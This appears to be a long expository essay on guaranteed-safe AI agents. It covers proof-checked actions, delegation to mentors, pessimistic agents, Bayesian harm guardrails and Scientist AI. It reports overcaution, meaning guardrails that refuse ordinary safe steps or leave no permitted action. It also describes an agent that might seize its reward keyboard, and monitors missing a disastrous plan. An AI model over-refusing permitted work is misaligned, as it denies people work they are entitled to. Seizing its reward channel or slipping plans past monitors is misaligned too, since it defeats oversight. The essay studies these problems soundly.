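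AI is now reducing the effort needed to produce formal proofs. Ammann cites 2025 work by Hubert and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to reach the level of mathematical olympiads, contests for gifted school students, in formal proof. ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects are meant to test whether AI can also help produce proofs for software and hardware fit for real use.

With this kind of help, a proof-based agent would spend far less time at its fallback when a proof exists but hasn't been found. It could also try many versions of a plan and choose one whose proof is easy. For decisions that can't wait for a search, designers can do the difficult proof beforehand, as with the braking car, and leave only a quick check for when the agent has to act.

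However, no amount of searching will get the original 12 MW proposal approved. In that world model, the worst-case chance of an overload is 0.00135, so a sound verifier can never prove that it is below 0.001. The proposal would pass if a better forecast gave the designers evidence that other demand would rise by at most 4 MW instead of 5, because the margin would then be four standard deviations.

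Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because the axioms and the statement to be proved are usually settled before the search for a proof begins. For a new medicine or a new way to run a power grid, much of the work is choosing the axioms.

AI can also help with this by extracting models from scientific papers or suggesting which assumption a failed proof needs. But a suggested assumption is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it. *Accountable partial understanding* sensibly allows AI to help produce formal evidence, provided that others can inspect it independently.

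### Formal checks on language-model agents

Provable guarantees suit agents that write software, because a program's behaviour follows from rules that people wrote down. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes a recent project in which the company Harmonic used its agent Aristotle on a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The agent fixed bugs and proved that a faster version of the code was equivalent to the original. If an agent may replace code only with a version it has proved equivalent, the fallback is mild, because without a proof the users keep a slower program that gives the same answers.

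Many agents also send messages, move files and spend money. A formal check can enforce a rule such as "no customer's file leaves the company" if the surrounding software records where each file goes. It can't enforce "send only helpful replies" without a definition of "helpful". An agent may therefore have a proof that it won't leak customers' files without having one that it does its job.

Refusals also add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of them safe, and the check wrongly refuses each step with an independent probability of 2%. The probability of finishing without a refusal is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of such tasks have at least one refusal. With 100 steps, only about 13% of tasks have none.

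Developers therefore need to measure how many good tasks a check prevents as well as how many bad actions it stops. Ammann's thesis measures progress by the kinds of system that engineers can verify and by how close the results are to real use, but neither measure counts the good tasks prevented. That number also depends on what the agent does after a check blocks an action. If the agent gives up, the whole task fails, but it may be able to find another route with an easier proof or ask a person to approve the step.

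## Agents that ask for help or accept a bounded risk

If an agent has no proof but can ask a person for help, it can leave the decision to that person and learn from what they do, rather than stay at its fallback. Designers can also weaken the condition for acting, so that the agent only has to show that the probability of harm is below some threshold. Asking for help requires a person who knows what to do, and accepting some risk requires probabilities that there is good reason to trust.

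### Traps

Suppose an agent must pull one of two levers at every step. The correct lever gives a reward of 1 each time, but if the agent ever pulls the wrong one, it gets 0 forever. Kosoy (2019) uses an example of this kind in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* to show that no unaided learner can be sure of avoiding such traps. If nothing tells the agent which lever is correct, any rule it follows will fail in at least one of the two possible worlds. The agent also can't fall back on doing nothing, since it must pull a lever at every step.

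Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees assume that no mistake is permanent, or that somebody resets the environment after each attempt. Many explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Kosoy's agent can instead delegate a step to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of choosing the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour in it. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, because the advisor never enters a trap. If not, the agent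 delegates. With the two levers, it only needs to delegate once.

Suppose the agent discounts a reward n steps away by a factor of γⁿ, so it looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy proves that its average loss per step, compared with the best policy, is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4). The number of delegations is typically at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Looking 10,000 times further ahead therefore cuts the bound on average loss to a tenth and raises the bound on delegations only tenfold. Both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses.

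The agent can do much better than its advisor. An advisor who chooses at random among safe actions meets Kosoy's requirements, even though an agent that always delegated to this advisor might get very little reward.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world models. Their agent gives each model a probability and updates it with experience. At each step it takes the most probable models, in order, until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy π with the best worst case among them:

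max over π of min over ν of V(π, ν).

Here ν ranges over the models the agent has kept, and V(π, ν) is the reward it expects from π if ν is true, with later rewards discounted. Cohen and Hutter call the result the pessimistic value. When β is 0.95, the models the agent ignores have a combined probability below 5%.

Such an agent rarely tries anything new, so it has a mentor. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The agent also defers if its pessimistic value is 0.

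Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls towards 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the agent chooses heads more than half the time.

Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause E, where E is any event that has never happened and that a computer can recognise within certain limits of time and memory. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. The proof uses the true world model, μ, and a model μ_E that agrees with μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

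1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so no observation changes the ratio of their probabilities.
2. The probability of μ is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so the same is true of μ_E.
3. If β is high enough, μ_E therefore stays among the models the agent considers.
4. Any action that causes E then has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent chooses something else or, if every action has value 0, defers to the mentor.

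If μ has prior probability w and μ_E has prior probability cw, the chance that the agent ever causes E first is at most (1 − β)/(cw). If w is 1% and c is 1/1,000, β must be at least 0.9999999 to keep this bound to 1% or less. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act alone for a while first could make w much larger.

Step 1 also means that experience doesn't remove this kind of caution, because the agent can't rule out μ_E until E happens. The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so if nobody has ever cured a certain disease, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave the first cure to its mentor.

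Cohen describes the trade-off in an online post, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is less likely to exceed human performance. Cohen doesn't know how useful an agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could confidently call safe, but he expects a lower level to prevent some disasters. For example, an agent might be unable to tell whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard, but a pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously would give that plan a low value because it would expect the plan to displease the operators.

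All these guarantees assume that the true environment is among the agent's models. If it isn't, even the most pessimistic model may be too optimistic. Cohen and Hutter can make the assumption nearly harmless by including every model that a computer could approximate, but then nobody can carry out the calculations. There is also no limit on how long the agent may take to "eventually" match its mentor.

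### How many questions the agent must ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace beliefs about world models with an assumption about similarity. Each situation is a point with n coordinates. If the agent takes an action in one situation that the mentor took in another, the chance of catastrophe rises by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

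This assumption alone doesn't let the agent avoid catastrophe while asking few questions. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, this range is divided into 1,000 equal sections, and which of two actions is right varies unpredictably from section to section. With L = 1, a wrong action causes a catastrophe with a probability of up to 0.0005, or 0.00025 on average. An agent that asks 100 questions over a million steps must guess in at least 900 sections. It will be wrong about 450,000 times, so it is practically certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this happens to every agent whose share of steps spent asking approaches 0 as runs get longer.

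They get a better result when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Their agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks at random from time to time, and also whenever its situation is too far from any in which the mentor has chosen the action it is considering. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep each mistake cheap. Over T steps, the agent's extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor is at most on the order of

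T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T,

and the number of questions is at most on the order of

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) log T,

if the situations stay within a fixed region.

These limits are encouraging for simple problems and weak for complicated ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limits over a million steps are 1% extra risk and 100,000 questions when n is 1, and 52% extra risk and about 720,000 questions when n is 10. A real agent might do better than these worst-case limits.

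*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about reward as well as safety. In environments with traps and infinitely many states, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to 0. The paper compares the rewards that the agent and the mentor would earn from the same starting point. Cohen and Hutter compare the two policies from the agent's current situation, so an agent stuck in a trap can count as doing well.

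This is a performance guarantee, which proof-based agents often lack, but its strength depends on how well the mentor performs. If the mentor always leaves the registers alone, an agent that does the same fully satisfies the guarantee.

### A cautious bound on harm

If there is nobody to ask, the agent might still act when the risk is small. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. The true probability depends on which theory of the world is correct, and nobody knows that, so the guardrail uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives.

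To decide which theories are plausible, it lists them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Suppose the true theory started with probability p. If α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true risk ≤ highest risk under any plausible theory

for every action at every time. The proof resembles a rule about fair bets. If the price of a share never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting price is at most δ. One divided by the true theory's probability behaves like such a price, so the chance that this probability ever falls below δp is at most δ. As long as it stays at or above δp, it is also above α, and the guardrail keeps the true theory.

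Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game with ten actions and up to 25 turns. The average reward of each action depended on ten hidden bits, so there were 1,024 theories. The game ended if a reward exceeded a certain limit, which made the machine explode, or if the guardrail rejected every action.

When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the risk over all theories. Each theory starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives a 90% guarantee only if α is below about 0.0001.

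Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when the threshold was 10%. The threshold applies to each turn separately, and an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Designers could limit the total risk over those turns to 1% by allowing 0.04% per turn. If the agent had no fixed lifetime, the risk allowed per turn would have to keep shrinking, like the error allowed for each update to a self-improving system.

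### Three models and no permitted action

Suppose an agent controls the coolant flow in a plant and may take an action only if the cautious bound on harm is at most 2%. It has three models of the plant. In model A, the plant works normally. In model B, a weak pipe may burst if the flow rises. In model C, the thermometer is faulty and the plant is overheating.

| Model | Probability | Harm if flow raised | Harm if flow lowered | Harm if agent waits |
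|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B | 6% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| C | 4% | 0.1% | 80% | 50% |
| Average | | 1.3% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Highest | | 20% | 80% | 50% |

If α is 0.03, the guardrail keeps all three models. Model C only just qualifies, because its probability of 0.04 is above 0.03 × 1. The guardrail then rejects raising the flow because of model B, and rejects lowering it or waiting because of model C, so no action is left.

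If α is 0.05, model C drops out. The guardrail then allows the agent to wait or to lower the flow, with a bound of 0.1% for each, but still forbids raising it. Yet raising the flow is the only action with an average risk below 2%. The small increase in α from 0.03 to 0.05 therefore takes the guardrail from permitting no action to permitting only the two with higher average risk. If the three models started out equally likely, the guarantee holds with a probability of about 91% at α = 0.03 and 85% at α = 0.05.

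In the simulated game, the episode ended when the agent ran out of permitted actions. The plant keeps running, so if the guardrail rejects every action, doing nothing still amounts to waiting. Designers would need to exempt some action from the threshold, such as the one with the lowest bound or a call to an operator. An operator with a second thermometer could find out whether model C is true.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. They ask whether anyone can limit how much the bound overestimates the risk, and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as Cohen and Hutter do.

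### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Bengio has since developed a system called Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed as an alternative to AI agents. Its main part is a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the training data separate "somebody claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. This is meant to stop it from acquiring goals of its own, because such goals could lead it to understate the danger of an action.

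As a guardrail, the Predictor estimates how likely an action is to cause a specified harm. The system compares this with the risk of abstaining, using the logarithm of the odds. If

log odds(harm if it acts) − log odds(harm if it abstains)

is above a threshold, it withholds the answer or action, and a fallback policy can take over.

This comparison would help in the plant. If abstaining means waiting, and the Predictor gives the average risks in the table, the log odds of harm are about 0.49 lower for raising the flow than for waiting, so the guardrail would allow it. As with Fallenstein and Soares's verifier, a worse fallback makes an action easier to approve. But the guardrail always allows abstaining, however dangerous it is. It also compares odds by their ratio, so a threshold that allows the odds to double lets an action raise the risk from 20% to 33% but blocks one that raises it from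 one in a billion to three in a billion.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if it would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail. Their main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

They group the possible Predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and C limits the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated false assurances, and that C is small because training doesn't reward such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

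The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available evidence, so it doesn't protect against a hazard that the evidence doesn't reveal.

LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the Predictor, since a more honest estimate of harm is both more useful and safer. But LawZero expects Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail for AI agents, and a guardrail still faces a trade-off, because even a perfect estimate of a 1.3% risk of harm doesn't determine whether to act. LawZero has also proposed experiments to test the theorem's assumptions.

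### Choosing a mentor, a prior and a threshold

A mentor has to be available as well as competent. Even one who can handle each question may fall behind when many agents ask at once, as Waymo's staff did. What the agent asks also matters. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person monitoring an agent may not recognise a complicated plan that leads to disaster, even though they would never carry out such a plan themselves. Asking "What would you do?" is therefore safer than asking "May I do this?", but it helps less with tasks that nobody knows how to do.

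Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent with no mentor that can always abstain for a reward of 0. It already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and it knows that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. They prove that if its situations all come from one fixed distribution, the agent can learn when to act, and its average loss falls to 0. It learns by trying its policy only in situations that are not too unfamiliar.

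If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent can't learn safely. Suppose acting is worth either 1 or −99 in all of them, and the agent can find out which only by acting. Liaw and Plaut conclude that it should abstain forever, even though acting might have been worth 1 every time.

An agent that relies on probabilities needs a defensible prior, the probabilities it starts with. The cautious bound requires the prior to include the true theory. α must be smaller when the prior gives the true theory less weight, and a smaller α lets less likely theories block an action. Somebody can always invent another theory in which the action is disastrous, so designers must justify the weight they give each theory, much as designers of a proof-based agent must justify its axioms.

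The threshold is a separate judgement about how much harm people will accept for useful actions. A threshold of zero may not be feasible even when the rules are clear. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks a rule, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. It warns that these refusals can create new risks.
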